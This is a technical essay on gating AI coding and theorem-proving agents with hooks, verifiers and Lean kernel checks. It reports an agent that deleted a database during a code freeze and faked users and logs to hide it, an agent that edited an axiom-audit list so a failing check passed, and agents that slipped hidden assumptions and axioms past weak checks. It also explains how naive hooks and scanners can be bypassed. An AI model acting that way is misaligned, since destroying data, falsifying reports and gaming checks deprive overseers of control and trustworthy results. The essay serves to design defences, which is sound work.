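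The definition of "hard" evidence requires only that a verifier can reach a verdict, so a program that accepts everything would make any event hard evidence. The quality of the check depends on whether the operator chose a verifier that tests the right property. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* cites a study in which 7.8% of the patches that had passed a coding benchmark's tests failed the developers' wider test suite. A harness using only the benchmark's tests would have accepted those patches.

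A *flaky* test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, can also let faulty code through if an agent keeps retrying. If a test detects a fault half the time, independently on each run, the chance that the same faulty code passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Aria can allow thirty retries more safely because an invalid proof doesn't become valid when Coq checks it again.

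The proposal also includes a formal claim about combining checks, the *gating proposition*. Suppose each of several *monitors* (simple programs that watch the agent's actions) enforces a safety property φᵢ, and each of several evidence checks covers a task Tⱼ. According to the proposition, the combined system enforces all the properties φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ and accepts the work only when it has verified evidence for all the tasks T₁ ∧ … ∧ Tₘ. The proof is a standard result about running such monitors side by side.

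The proposition assumes that no two monitors watch the same events and that the groups of verifiers are independent. The first assumption is restrictive, because even in the proposal's coding example two monitors both have to watch file writes. One limits which folders the agent can write to, and the other checks whether the agent reads a password and then writes a file. The proposal has a method for overlapping monitors, but the work of checking the combination can then grow exponentially with the size of the system. The proposition also assumes that each monitor enforces its property, so it gives no reason to trust a badly chosen test.

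### Whether required evidence is a gate

Evidence-gated submission gates the harness's acceptance of a task as complete, provided the agent has no other way to get the task accepted. In the case of the invented court decisions, the harm came from filing the brief, so a gate of this kind could have prevented it. If the lawyer's software had blocked the brief's release until every citation matched a real case, the court would not have received it.

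*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* discusses an incident in which a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Checking the actual database before accepting the agent's work would have exposed the false report, but the data would already have been gone. The paper acknowledges that preventing the damage requires a permission check, a sandbox or human approval before the action.

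Gorinevski describes a less dramatic case of the same problem. An agent designing hardware repeatedly skipped the required checks before *synthesis*, the step that turns a written description of a circuit into a network of logic elements, and each failed run wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. Nidus now rejects a delivery unless there is evidence for every earlier check, in the right order. This stops an agent from delivering work with skipped steps, but unless something also controls the synthesis command, the agent could still start an expensive run too early and then be unable to deliver the result.

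Many existing products collect the necessary evidence without requiring it. The proposal surveys the public documentation for twelve agent systems. Eleven capture tool output and nine capture file changes, but only two document a gate on submission. One is GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate largely depends on the checks that a project's developers have set up. The other is OSWorld, a benchmark that scores agents by checking the results of their actions. Some of the other systems may have undocumented gates.

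The proposal also includes an audit of 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system reported success on work that was wrong, incomplete or harmful. For each, it names the least evidence that would have prevented acceptance:

| Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A lookup of the cited source | 8 |
| A captured log | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| Human approval | 5 |
| A check of some external system | 3 |
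| A screenshot | 1 |

The classification depends on judgments about what would have happened, and those judgments were made in support of the proposal. Still, most of the checks are ordinary, and a program could run them.

Human approval is harder to fit into the scheme because a verifier can confirm that an approval exists and refers to the right version of the work, but not that the person examined the work before approving it. For open-ended tasks with no checkable standard, such as writing a letter, the proposal applies checks only when the agent tries to send the result. The harness can then require a matching recipient, text and attachments, as well as an earlier approval.

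## Hooks that report or refuse

A hook is a script that the harness runs whenever a chosen event occurs, so the agent doesn't have to remember to run it. A hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, so it can stop an agent from deleting a database halfway through a task. An evidence check at the end of the task runs too late to prevent the deletion.

### From an event to a refusal

Suppose a team has agreed on the formal statement of a theorem and stored it in a file named `Statement.lean`. Agents may write proofs elsewhere but must not change that file. Following the format in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the team adds this to its Claude Code settings:

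```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/protect.py"]
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `PreToolUse` event occurs after the model has written a tool call and before Claude Code carries it out. The *matcher* limits the hook to the tools for editing and writing files, and the innermost block specifies the script to run.

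When the agent tries to edit the protected file, Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher, finds a match and starts the script. It passes the script a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data. The fields that matter here are:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": {
    "file_path": "/home/team/proof/Statement.lean",
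    "old_string": "error < 0.01",
    "new_string": "error < 0.1"
  }
}
```

Claude Code expands relative paths before it runs the hook, so an agent can't get past the check by writing the path in a shorter form. The script recognizes the protected file and prints a decision:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "The statement is final. Prove it as written."
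  }
}
```

Claude Code then cancels the edit and gives the model the reason. The file hasn't changed, and the agent can go on with its turn.

Besides `deny`, a script can return `ask`, which asks the user to decide, or `allow`, which skips the usual permission prompt but doesn't override a rule in the settings that forbids the call. In unattended runs, it can also return `defer`, which ends the turn and saves the call so that another program can collect an answer and resume. If a script prints nothing and finishes normally, the call goes through the usual permission process.

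The script can also refuse more simply through its *exit code*, the number every program returns when it finishes. If the script writes its reason to the error output and exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model.

When a hook refuses an action, Claude Code gives the reason to the model. It shows the user the reason for an `ask` and writes the reason for an `allow` only to a debug log. A refusal message is therefore a good place to tell the agent what to do instead, as "Prove it as written" does.

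Several hooks can match the same call. Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest answer, so one `deny` overrides any approvals. Anthropic warns in its guide to hooks that every script still runs to completion, so if a second hook copies each proposed edit to an outside server, it will copy the refused edit too.

A `deny` also holds when the user has turned permission prompts off. However, in some setups without centrally managed settings, a *mod* (a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a hook blocked.

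### Before an action, after it and at the end of a turn

Claude Code has 33 events to which an operator can attach a hook. The effect of exit code 2 depends on the event:

| Event | When it occurs | Effect of exit code 2 | What the hook is too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | The call doesn't run | Earlier calls |
| `PostToolUse` | After a call succeeds | The model reads the script's message | The call |
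| `PostToolBatch` | After a group of parallel calls | The agent's loop stops before the model's next response | Every call in the group |
| `Stop` | When the agent finishes responding | The agent has to continue working | Everything done during the turn |

A hook that runs after an action is useful when the result can still be corrected. A team can use one to reformat each edited file or check its style. It can't recover a deleted database, but it can sometimes prevent an action's later effects. For example, if a command has printed a password, a `PostToolUse` hook can replace the output before the model reads it.

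Other rules apply only to finished work. Suppose an agent renames a function that twenty files use. The program won't compile until the agent has changed all twenty, so a hook that required a successful build after every edit would refuse correct edits partway through the rename. It is reasonable to require a successful build at the end of the turn.

A `Stop` hook, which runs at the end of a turn, can also catch omissions that a `PreToolUse` hook misses. If the agent skipped the tests, the `Stop` hook can run them and send the agent back to work if they fail. It can also scan every file in the project, including those the agent changed through shell commands.

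A session can still end with failing tests even if a `Stop` hook requires them to pass. The `Stop` event doesn't occur if the user interrupts, and a server error triggers a different event that can't block anything. After a `Stop` hook has refused eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn with a warning. Operators can raise that limit. The `Stop` event also occurs whenever the agent finishes responding, even if it has only asked a question.

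### When the hook itself fails

Engineers say that a safeguard *fails open* if a fault in it lets the action through, and *fails closed* if a fault blocks the action. Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can change this for scripts and for hooks that call a web service by setting `onFailure` to `block`. The outcomes for a script that runs before a tool call are:

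| What happens to the script | Default outcome for the call | Outcome with `onFailure` set to `block` |
|---|---|---|
| It exits with code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| It exits with code 0 and prints a valid refusal | Blocked | Blocked |
| It exits with code 0 and prints nothing | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| It exits with code 1 and prints no JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| It exits with code 1 but prints a valid approval | Goes ahead | Blocked |
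| It exits with code 0 but prints malformed JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| It can't start, perhaps because its path is wrong | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| It exceeds its time limit | Goes ahead | Blocked |

A call that "goes ahead" still has to pass any other permission checks.

The easiest mistake is to use `exit 1` to refuse a call. Unix programs conventionally use exit code 1 to signal failure, but Claude Code lets the call through. A Python script also exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a crash in `protect.py` would leave the theorem statement unprotected. Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript, but nobody may be reading it in an unattended session.

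Timeouts matter most for hooks that consult another service. A script hook has ten minutes by default. If the service hangs for longer than that, Claude Code cancels the hook, discards anything it printed and lets the tool call continue. But in an application built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, if the developer supplies the hook as a function and it times out before a tool call, the call is blocked.

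Even `onFailure` can't catch a script that fails but appears to succeed. One of Anthropic's example scripts refuses commands containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script uses a program called `jq` to extract the command from the JSON. If `jq` is missing, the script gets an empty command, finds no `rm -rf` in it and exits with code 0, the same result Claude Code gets for a harmless command. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` first, but the script doesn't check that it's installed.

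Formatting can cause the same problem. If a shell's startup file prints a greeting before the script prints its refusal, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision. It also ignores a `permissionDecision` in the wrong part of the JSON. Claude Code doesn't show an error notice in either case.

The only reliable way to find such faults is to test the hook. The team protecting `Statement.lean` could ask the agent to edit that file in a copy of the project and confirm that Claude Code blocks the edit. It could then rename the script and try again, to see what happens when the hook can't start. It should repeat the tests on each kind of machine its agents use. On Windows machines without Git Bash, for instance, Claude Code sends shell commands through a PowerShell tool, so a hook that matches only the `Bash` tool never runs.

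Some hooks can't fail closed. The `onFailure` setting has no effect on a `Stop` hook, because blocking would send the agent back to work on a fault it can't repair. It also has no effect on background scripts, because Claude Code doesn't wait for them before it acts.

Failing closed can also block harmless work. If a hook on shell commands breaks, the agent can't run even a command that lists files until somebody repairs the script. That disruption is reasonable if the hook protects a production database, but not if it only tidies formatting.

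### Aria's five hooks

Aria, the system that writes Coq proofs, uses hooks both before actions and at the end of a turn. Kan and colleagues describe five in a simplified version of its program:

| Hook | When it runs | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| `check_imports` | Before a file edit | A new import of another module |
| `no_banned` | Before a file edit | A new `admit`, `Admitted` or axiom |
| `safe_command` | Before a shell command | Commands that build the project or delete files |
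| `iris_lint` | At the end of a turn | Departures from Iris's coding conventions |
| `verify_proof` | At the end of a turn | A proof that Coq rejects, or a missing or altered target lemma |

The first hook, `check_imports`, restricts the agent to the modules already available in the file. These were enough for the lemmas in the experiments, which human experts had already proved. In a new project, a correct proof might need another module. The hook would then produce a *false block*, which means refusing an action that the rule was not meant to forbid.

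`no_banned` checks only what an edit adds, so the agent can work on its own lemma even if another lemma in the file is unfinished.

`safe_command` blocks build commands because the harness already checks the changed file after every turn, and a mistaken build could leave outdated compiled files that a person would have to delete. Kan and colleagues wanted the Iris run, which took about 380 hours of model time, to proceed without human intervention.

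`verify_proof` must run at the end of the turn because Coq can check a proof only after the edits are in place. It also looks for the target lemma. Otherwise, an agent could delete a difficult lemma or weaken its claim and leave a file that compiles.

The style linter could have checked each edit before it reached the disk, but Kan and colleagues run it afterward so that the model can first concentrate on finding a working proof. In one example, the first version handles every case separately, including a long series of steps that consist only of the command `done`. A later rewrite replaces that series with a single command. A linter that refused the first version would have forced the agent to find the proof and its elegant form at the same time.

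In the simplified program, a linter error fails the attempt, just as a Coq error does. The full system leaves style to the later polishing stage, which never causes the agent to lose a correct proof.

Claude Code runs the three pre-action hooks as ordinary `PreToolUse` scripts. The two end-of-turn hooks run in Aria's *driver*, the program that starts each Claude Code session and decides whether to retry. If the agent kept failing a `Stop` hook, Claude Code would eventually override the hook and let the turn end. Aria's driver instead records a lemma as failed if the thirtieth attempt doesn't pass.

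The end-of-turn check also gives some protection if an earlier hook breaks. If `no_banned` crashed and an `Admitted` reached the file, the harness would still have to confirm that the target lemma was present and proved before accepting it.

Kan and colleagues don't report how often each hook refused an action, and they ran no comparison without the hooks, so we don't know how many violations the hooks prevented. The restrictions did leave the agent enough freedom to prove all 4,257 Iris lemmas.

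### FormalFlow's two scanners

FormalFlow's scanners are hooks on a different event. Continuous integration runs them when an agent proposes a change to the shared repository. By then the agent has already edited its own copy of the files, but a scanner can still protect the shared version by blocking the merge.

When reviewers kept finding the same kind of failure, Lu and colleagues wrote a check for it and submitted the check as a pull request. These scanners started in report-only mode, which lets a team see what a check would have refused before false blocks hold up work.

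Two of the scanners looked for unproved steps that agents had turned into assumptions. The *proof-debt scanner* flags names associated with such assumptions in theorems that represent results from the paper. The other scanner flags a *conclusion-shaped hypothesis*, an assumption that repeats what the theorem is supposed to prove. A very simple example would be:

```lean
theorem error_small (x : Nat) (h : x < 10) : x < 10 := h
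```

The theorem's conclusion is that `x` is less than 10, but its hypothesis `h` is the same statement, and the proof is just `h`. Lean accepts this, and a check for `sorry` placeholders passes because the proof contains none.

Lu and colleagues later ran the final proof-debt scanner on old versions of the project. It flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May 2026. It flagged none from 11 May, the day the scanner entered continuous integration, through 5 June.

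These figures are only weak evidence that the scanner kept the problem from returning. The count had already reached zero on the day the scanner entered continuous integration, so automatic reports and blocked merges can't explain most of the fall. At the time, the team was restoring theorem statements to match the paper, and those repairs probably account for much of the fall. Afterward, agents may have avoided the flagged patterns because the scanner blocked them, because the review instructions had improved, or because most of the statements were already settled.

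The figures also don't show whether blocking works better than reporting. To find out, the team would have had to leave the scanner in report-only mode while agents were still introducing these assumptions, count the findings nobody repaired, and then switch to blocking. A team trying to finish a proof has little reason to do that.

A count of zero explicit `sorry` placeholders didn't mean the proof was finished, either. The count was one through 8 May, rose as high as ten during the repairs and reached zero only on 23 May. Some of the progress may therefore have come from replacing hidden assumptions with visible gaps. That was still an improvement, because agents and reviewers can easily find a `sorry` and assign someone to remove it.

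### Cases that test the definition

A script is a hook only if it runs without relying on the agent to start it. FormalFlow's standing instructions tell the agent to scan for `sorry`. However reliable that scan is, it is advisory, because it runs only if the agent follows the instruction. The same scan would be a hook if continuous integration ran it on every proposed change.

Claude Code's skills fall between these cases. A skill can contain hooks, but they become active only after the user or the agent invokes the skill, and then stay active for the rest of the session. If a company puts its security checks in a "secure operations" skill and leaves the agent to decide when to use it, the agent may never invoke the skill, and the checks would never run.

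Some hooks only deliver instructions. In a long session, Claude Code summarizes the conversation to save space, and the summary may omit an important rule. A hook can put the rule back into the context after every summary. The model may still not follow it, so the rule remains advisory. Anthropic recommends wording such text as information about the project, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against *prompt injection*, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

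A hook can also get its verdict from another language model. In a *prompt hook*, Claude Code sends a model the event details and a question, and the model returns yes or no with a reason. An *agent hook* also gives the model tools, so it can read files before returning a verdict. Anthropic describes agent hooks as experimental and recommends ordinary scripts for production use.

These hooks do block actions, because Claude Code enforces a refusal regardless of what the working agent decides, but the judge's verdict can be wrong. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one run out of 100, and the judge misses one attempt in ten. If the two errors are independent, a violation gets through in one run out of 1,000. But a document that misleads the agent may well mislead the judge too, in which case the hook will miss more than one attempt in ten.

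The judge may also rely on the agent's account of its own actions. When Claude calls the shell tool, it can add a description such as "Run test suite", which Claude Code passes to the hook. A prompt hook can't open the script that the command runs, so it can use only the command and the agent's description.

False blocks add up as well. If a judge wrongly refuses 1% of acceptable calls, independently each time, an agent that makes 200 acceptable calls has about an 87% chance of at least one false block. If a prompt hook refuses a tool call before it runs, the turn ends by default, which could leave an overnight job idle until morning. An operator can change this setting so that the agent receives the reason and continues.

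A script gives consistent verdicts, but it may check words when the rule concerns meaning. Another of Anthropic's short examples refuses any shell command that begins with `rm`. Suppose an operator used it to enforce the rule "do not delete files":

| Command | What it does | What the hook does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm old.log` | Deletes a file | Refuses it |
| `rmdir empty` | Removes an empty folder | Refuses it |
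| `cd build && rm old.log` | Deletes a file in another folder | Lets it through |
| `find . -delete` | Deletes everything in the current folder | Lets it through |

The script works as written on all four, but it enforces the rule correctly on only the first. A longer list of patterns would catch more cases but still wouldn't cover every program that can delete a file. Anthropic describes Claude Code's own filter for deciding which shell commands trigger a hook as best-effort too, and recommends the permission system instead for strict prohibitions.

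FormalFlow's scanners have the same weakness. An agent could give an unproved assumption a name that the proof-debt scanner doesn't recognize. In the example above, it could also replace the assumption `x < 10` with `¬ (10 ≤ x)`, which means the same thing for natural numbers. A scanner that compared only the text would miss the repetition.

Word matching works better when the forbidden thing has a fixed spelling. Coq recognizes `Admitted` only under that name, so an agent can't disguise the command with a synonym. For this part of Aria's rule, the text that `no_banned` searches for is almost the same as what the rule forbids.

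## The proof assistant's kernel as a gate

Aria's hooks search an agent's edits for forbidden words. A proof kernel instead checks the finished proof that the text produces, so an agent can't get an invalid step through by rewording it.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean users call the short commands in a proof *tactics*. A tactic is a program that can work in any way its author likes, including by running a long search or calling a language model. It produces part of a *proof term*, a complete argument in Lean's core language. When the tactics have finished, Lean passes the term and the statement to the kernel, which accepts the theorem only if the term proves the statement. Coq works the same way.

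In both systems a statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type of natural numbers. To check a proof, the kernel calculates the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here is the theorem from the rejection report, that P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P, with its term written out in Lean:

```lean
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
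  fun h : P ∧ Q => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The term is a function that takes a proof `h` of P ∧ Q and returns a proof of Q ∧ P. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of both statements. The kernel calculates the types from the smallest parts outward:

| Part of the term | Its type |
|---|---|
| `h` | P ∧ Q |
| `h.right` | Q |
| `h.left` | P |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | Q ∧ P |
| The whole function | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |

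The last type matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had put `h.left` first, the function would have type P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, which doesn't match. Lean's front end would normally report that mistake before the term reached the kernel. The kernel's check matters when a bug in a tactic or the front end lets a bad term through.

The kernel calculates the same types whether a mathematician wrote the term or an agent guessed it on the twenty-eighth attempt. A team that relies on the theorem therefore has to trust the kernel but not the agent.

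### Origins in Automath and LCF

N. G. de Bruijn began the Automath project in 1967. Its users wrote complete proofs in a formal language, and a program checked them. De Bruijn kept the language simple so that the checker could be small and other people could write their own. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check, however complicated the software that found them.

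Robin Milner built his first proof checker, LCF (named after the Logic for Computable Functions), at Stanford in the early 1970s. It stored every step of every proof, so long proofs filled the computer's memory. Milner and his colleagues designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to keep theorems and discard their proofs.

The programming language ML was created to let users write their own proof-search programs safely. It gives theorems a protected type. Only the functions that carry out the logic's rules of inference can create an object of that type, and each function checks that its rule applies. Users can write any program to search for a proof, but the program can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions.

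Both designs gate the creation of theorems. If a system keeps only the theorem, someone who doubts the result later has to rerun the original program. If it keeps the proof term, as Lean and Coq do, a second program can check the term on another machine. The stricter checks for Lean depend on having the proof term.

### Why "it compiles" is weaker than "it is proved"

The kernel checks whether a proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms already declared, and any file can add an axiom. The kernel is correct to accept a proof containing `sorry`, because the conclusion follows from the axiom `sorryAx`.

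Here a second false theorem inherits the axiom from the first:

```lean
theorem two_lt_one : 2 < 1 := by
  sorry

theorem three_lt_two : 3 < 2 :=
  Nat.succ_lt_succ two_lt_one

#print axioms three_lt_two
-- 'three_lt_two' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second theorem is the first with one added to each side. Lean prints no warning for it, but the command `#print axioms`, which lists a theorem's axioms, shows the dependence.

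The Lean Language Reference tells readers to check that the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` is used to treat related objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. It makes them equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type known to contain one.

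An unexpected axiom can appear even when no step is missing. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result unchecked. This can be far faster than evaluating the calculation in the kernel, but anyone who relies on the theorem must also trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Lean records this dependence as an axiom, which was named `Lean.trustCompiler` up to version 4.28. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation.

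Running `#print axioms` and reading the list is an evidence check. Lu and colleagues turned this check into a gate by building it into FormalFlow's compilation. One of the project's files lists the theorems to monitor and the axioms expected for each. When Lean compiles this file, it stops with an error if any theorem's actual axioms differ from those expected. Continuous integration compiles the file for every pull request that changes Lean code.

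By June 2026 the audit contained 68 assertions that a theorem uses only the standard axioms, and 228 weaker ones that a theorem doesn't depend on `sorryAx`. The audit is only reliable if its list of expected axioms is correct, and an agent once edited that list to make a failing check pass. It also can't detect the unproved assumptions that FormalFlow's scanners look for, because those are hypotheses rather than axioms.

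### What the stricter checkers compare and trust

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for *honest* and *malicious* proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes or expose bugs in a tactic, but its author was trying to write a valid one. A malicious proof is designed to mislead. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

Developers train many theorem-proving models by rewarding them for each proof that a checker accepts. A model trained this way can exploit a flaw in the checker without intending to deceive, and GasStationManager, the pseudonymous author of a checker named SafeVerify, argued in a May 2025 forum thread that it will do so once it finds one.

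Six checks are in common use for Lean. All of them assume the kernel is correct, and none can verify that the formal statement is the one its author intended.

| Check | What it examines | Compares the theorem with a separate copy of the statement? | What else it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation without warnings | The current file, as Lean builds it | No | The imported files, including their axioms, and Lean's record of what the kernel accepted |
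| `#print axioms` | Every axiom the theorem depends on | No | The authors of the imported files, and Lean's record |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs, which it sends through the kernel again | No | The format of the compiled files and the computer that built them |
| SafeVerify | The submission's stored proofs, sent through the kernel again, and their axioms | Yes | The imported files and the computer that compiled the submission |
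| Comparator | The whole submission, sent through the kernel again, and its axioms | Yes | Comparator itself and the sandbox in which it compiles the submission |
| `verify_proof` | The axioms, and any code marked unsafe | Yes | Lean's record of what the kernel accepted |

Even if the kernel is correct, a bug in how Lean processes proofs in parallel and combines results from many files could leave a theorem on record that the kernel never checked. lean4checker guards against this by *replaying* the proofs, reading them from the compiled files and sending them through the kernel again. With `--fresh`, it replays the imported files too. Lean has included the tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.

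Replaying a file doesn't show that it contains the right theorem. If an agent was supposed to prove a hard conjecture and submitted a valid proof of 1 + 1 = 2, lean4checker would report no error. Rute (2025) therefore proposed in *A better Lean checker* that Lean's developers provide an official tool to compare each proof with a reference statement written by someone else. He wanted any false acceptance by this tool to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug.

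SafeVerify already made this comparison, but without official support. According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool takes two compiled files, a target and a submission. The target contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, which the submission should supply. SafeVerify checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and type, and that definitions are unchanged unless the target left them unfinished. Without the second check, an agent could keep the wording of a theorem while changing what one of its terms means.

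SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files, and it runs only after something else has compiled the submission. Compiling Lean code can run programs the submitter wrote. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the precautions this requires. A harness compiles the submission in a fresh sandbox without network access and keeps the compiled target where the agent can't reach it.

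Comparator, the official tool that followed Rute's proposal, includes the sandbox. It compiles the trusted statement and the submission in isolation, exports the proof, and checks the exported version outside the sandbox. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to judge attempts at 68 conjectures based on open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The agent and Comparator run in separate isolated environments. Only the agent's Lean source passes between them, so changes the agent makes to its own copy of Lean can't affect the verdict.

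FormalFlow's team added a Comparator check in July 2026, after finishing the proof. They exported the main theorem and every definition it depends on to a single file, which imports only Mathlib and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator confirmed that the library's proof establishes this statement without additional axioms. A mathematician can now read that file to see exactly what the project proved, instead of searching through 337 files.

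### The cost of replaying proofs

Chris Bailey, another participant in Rute's thread, doubted that one tool could serve everyone. He argued that full replay suits a high-profile result but takes too long for a training loop, in which a model may produce thousands of proofs before each update.

The company Axiom Math built `verify_proof` for this kind of work as part of AXLE, a cloud service for processing Lean proofs. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate compromise. The tool compares the statement and checks the axioms, but it assumes that the kernel checked every theorem on Lean's record in the normal way. It therefore does not protect against a submission crafted to violate that assumption.

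They compared three tools on 1,000 requests from the service's users, running each on the same type of machine:

| Tool | Median time per proof | Time for all 1,000 | Requests with a verdict within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 seconds | 2.6 hours | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 10.3 hours | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 42 hours | 93.8% |

A minute and a half is a short wait for checking a finished theorem once, but an agent that needs a verdict after each of thirty attempts would wait 45 minutes in total. An operator can instead run the fast check on every attempt and Comparator only on the proof that will be kept. Usually only the acceptance of the final result needs a gate, since a wrong verdict on an earlier draft does little harm if the final check catches it.

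This arrangement works less well in training, where the verdict on every attempt can affect the model. If the fast check accepts invalid proofs, training rewards them, and a strict check at the end comes too late to prevent that.

### How often compiled proofs fail a stricter check

*Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) reports results for Claude Code running Opus 4.5 on 300 problems from six collections. Of the agent's 139 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, 118 passed SafeVerify and 21 (15%) did not.

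Most of the failures Patel saw came from `native_decide`. Many uses were innocuous, such as confirming that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In a more serious case, the problem asked for the number of pairs of sets that meet a condition, and the whole proof was an instruction to count them by computer. Human contestants can't do that in the competition the problem came from.

In most of the 21 failures, SafeVerify rejected the proof because the kernel hadn't checked a calculation, which may well have been correct, so the failures don't amount to 21 false theorems. If the rule is that the kernel must check every step, such a rejection is correct. An operator who only wants to know whether the theorem is true might accept the compiler's answer and consider the rejection a false block. Patel hadn't told the models to avoid `native_decide`, and thought a simple instruction would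 have prevented most of its use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms even after being told not to. 39 of its 45 compiled solutions passed, compared with 90 of 92 for GPT-5.1 Codex. Patel didn't give a full breakdown of the failures, so it isn't clear how many had a fault worse than an unchecked calculation.

A later audit found proofs with real gaps. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three small prover models from 2025 on four benchmarks. Their ordinary check was to compile each proof and search it for `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that passed.

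Two of the models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. The third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced them only on the PutnamBench benchmark, which has 659 university competition problems in the version Vamshi and Yang used. The table shows how many of those problems were solved with 128 attempts at each. *Search* is their method of planning a proof in stages, and *sampling* means asking the model for a complete proof each time.

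| Model and method | Solved according to the ordinary check | Solved after the axiom audit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, sampling | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, search | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel, sampling | 22 | 22 |
| Goedel, search | 36 | 36 |

With search, DeepSeek trails Goedel by eleven problems after the audit, though it appeared to lead by eight before it. The audit removed about the same share of DeepSeek's results with either method, 44% for sampling and 43% for search. Search produced more invalid proofs mainly because it produced more proofs overall.

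These results show that compiling a file and searching for `sorry` can overstate a model's results by three-quarters or more, and that adding one line per theorem is enough to find the gaps. They come from small models running on a Lean version from early 2025, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so they don't show how often a current agent submits a proof with a hidden gap.

An agent's proof can also inherit an axiom from code the agent didn't write. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 theorems from existing software projects. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 of its proofs used no axioms beyond the standard ones. Some lemmas in these projects depend on `sorryAx` or native evaluation, and any proof that uses such a lemma does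 too.

Running the same model in Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a fresh reviewer, raised the stricter count to 96. At least seven of the theorems therefore had a cleaner proof that the agent alone hadn't found. The company that makes the framework ran this evaluation, and the two setups had different budgets.

### How much replay adds

The failures in these three evaluations mostly involved axioms, which `#print axioms` would reveal without any replay. Xin and colleagues asked whether replay catches much else. Comparator agreed with `verify_proof` on all 938 requests for which it reached a verdict. They conclude that AI-written proofs rarely need the stronger protection.

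The two tools agreed on all 938 requests, but only the 58 proofs they accepted provide evidence about whether invalid proofs slip past `verify_proof`, since both tools rejected the other 880. With no bad proof among those 58, the true rate of invalid proofs among those accepted could still be about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The requests also came from the company's own service, and a model trained for a long time against `verify_proof` might produce invalid proofs that pass it more often than these users did.

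In all seven disagreements with SafeVerify, it wrongly rejected a proof that the other two tools accepted. Lean gives some private helper lemmas different internal names when it compiles them in different files. SafeVerify looked for the original names and reported the lemmas as missing. A stricter checker can therefore reject valid proofs for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) compared SafeVerify and Comparator on proofs by a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model attempted 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and SafeVerify accepted its answers to 147. Comparator rejected the answers to five of these, all involving Lean statements with an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because the check ran out of computing resources, which brought the total to 144.

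The evidence strongly supports checking axioms, which takes little effort and often changes the result. The case for comparing statements and replaying proofs depends more on the harm a false acceptance would do than on how often these checks have caught something. A team paying a bounty for a proof, or running software whose safety depends on one, can reasonably spend 96 seconds to rule out a rare failure. The Lean Language Reference reserves Comparator for similar high-risk cases, including prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

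### Independent checkers

Proof checkers are programs, and they have had bugs. If the kernel has a bug, replaying a proof through it will probably repeat the mistake. Comparator can therefore also send the proof to nanoda, a checker that other developers wrote independently in a different language, Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena offers more checkers that users can run by hand.

If a team requires every checker to accept a proof, an invalid proof gets through only when all of them wrongly accept it. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly accept one invalid proof in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 100 million. The real improvement is probably smaller, because both programs implement the same logic and their authors may have misunderstood the same difficult rule. A flaw in the logic itself would affect every correct implementation.

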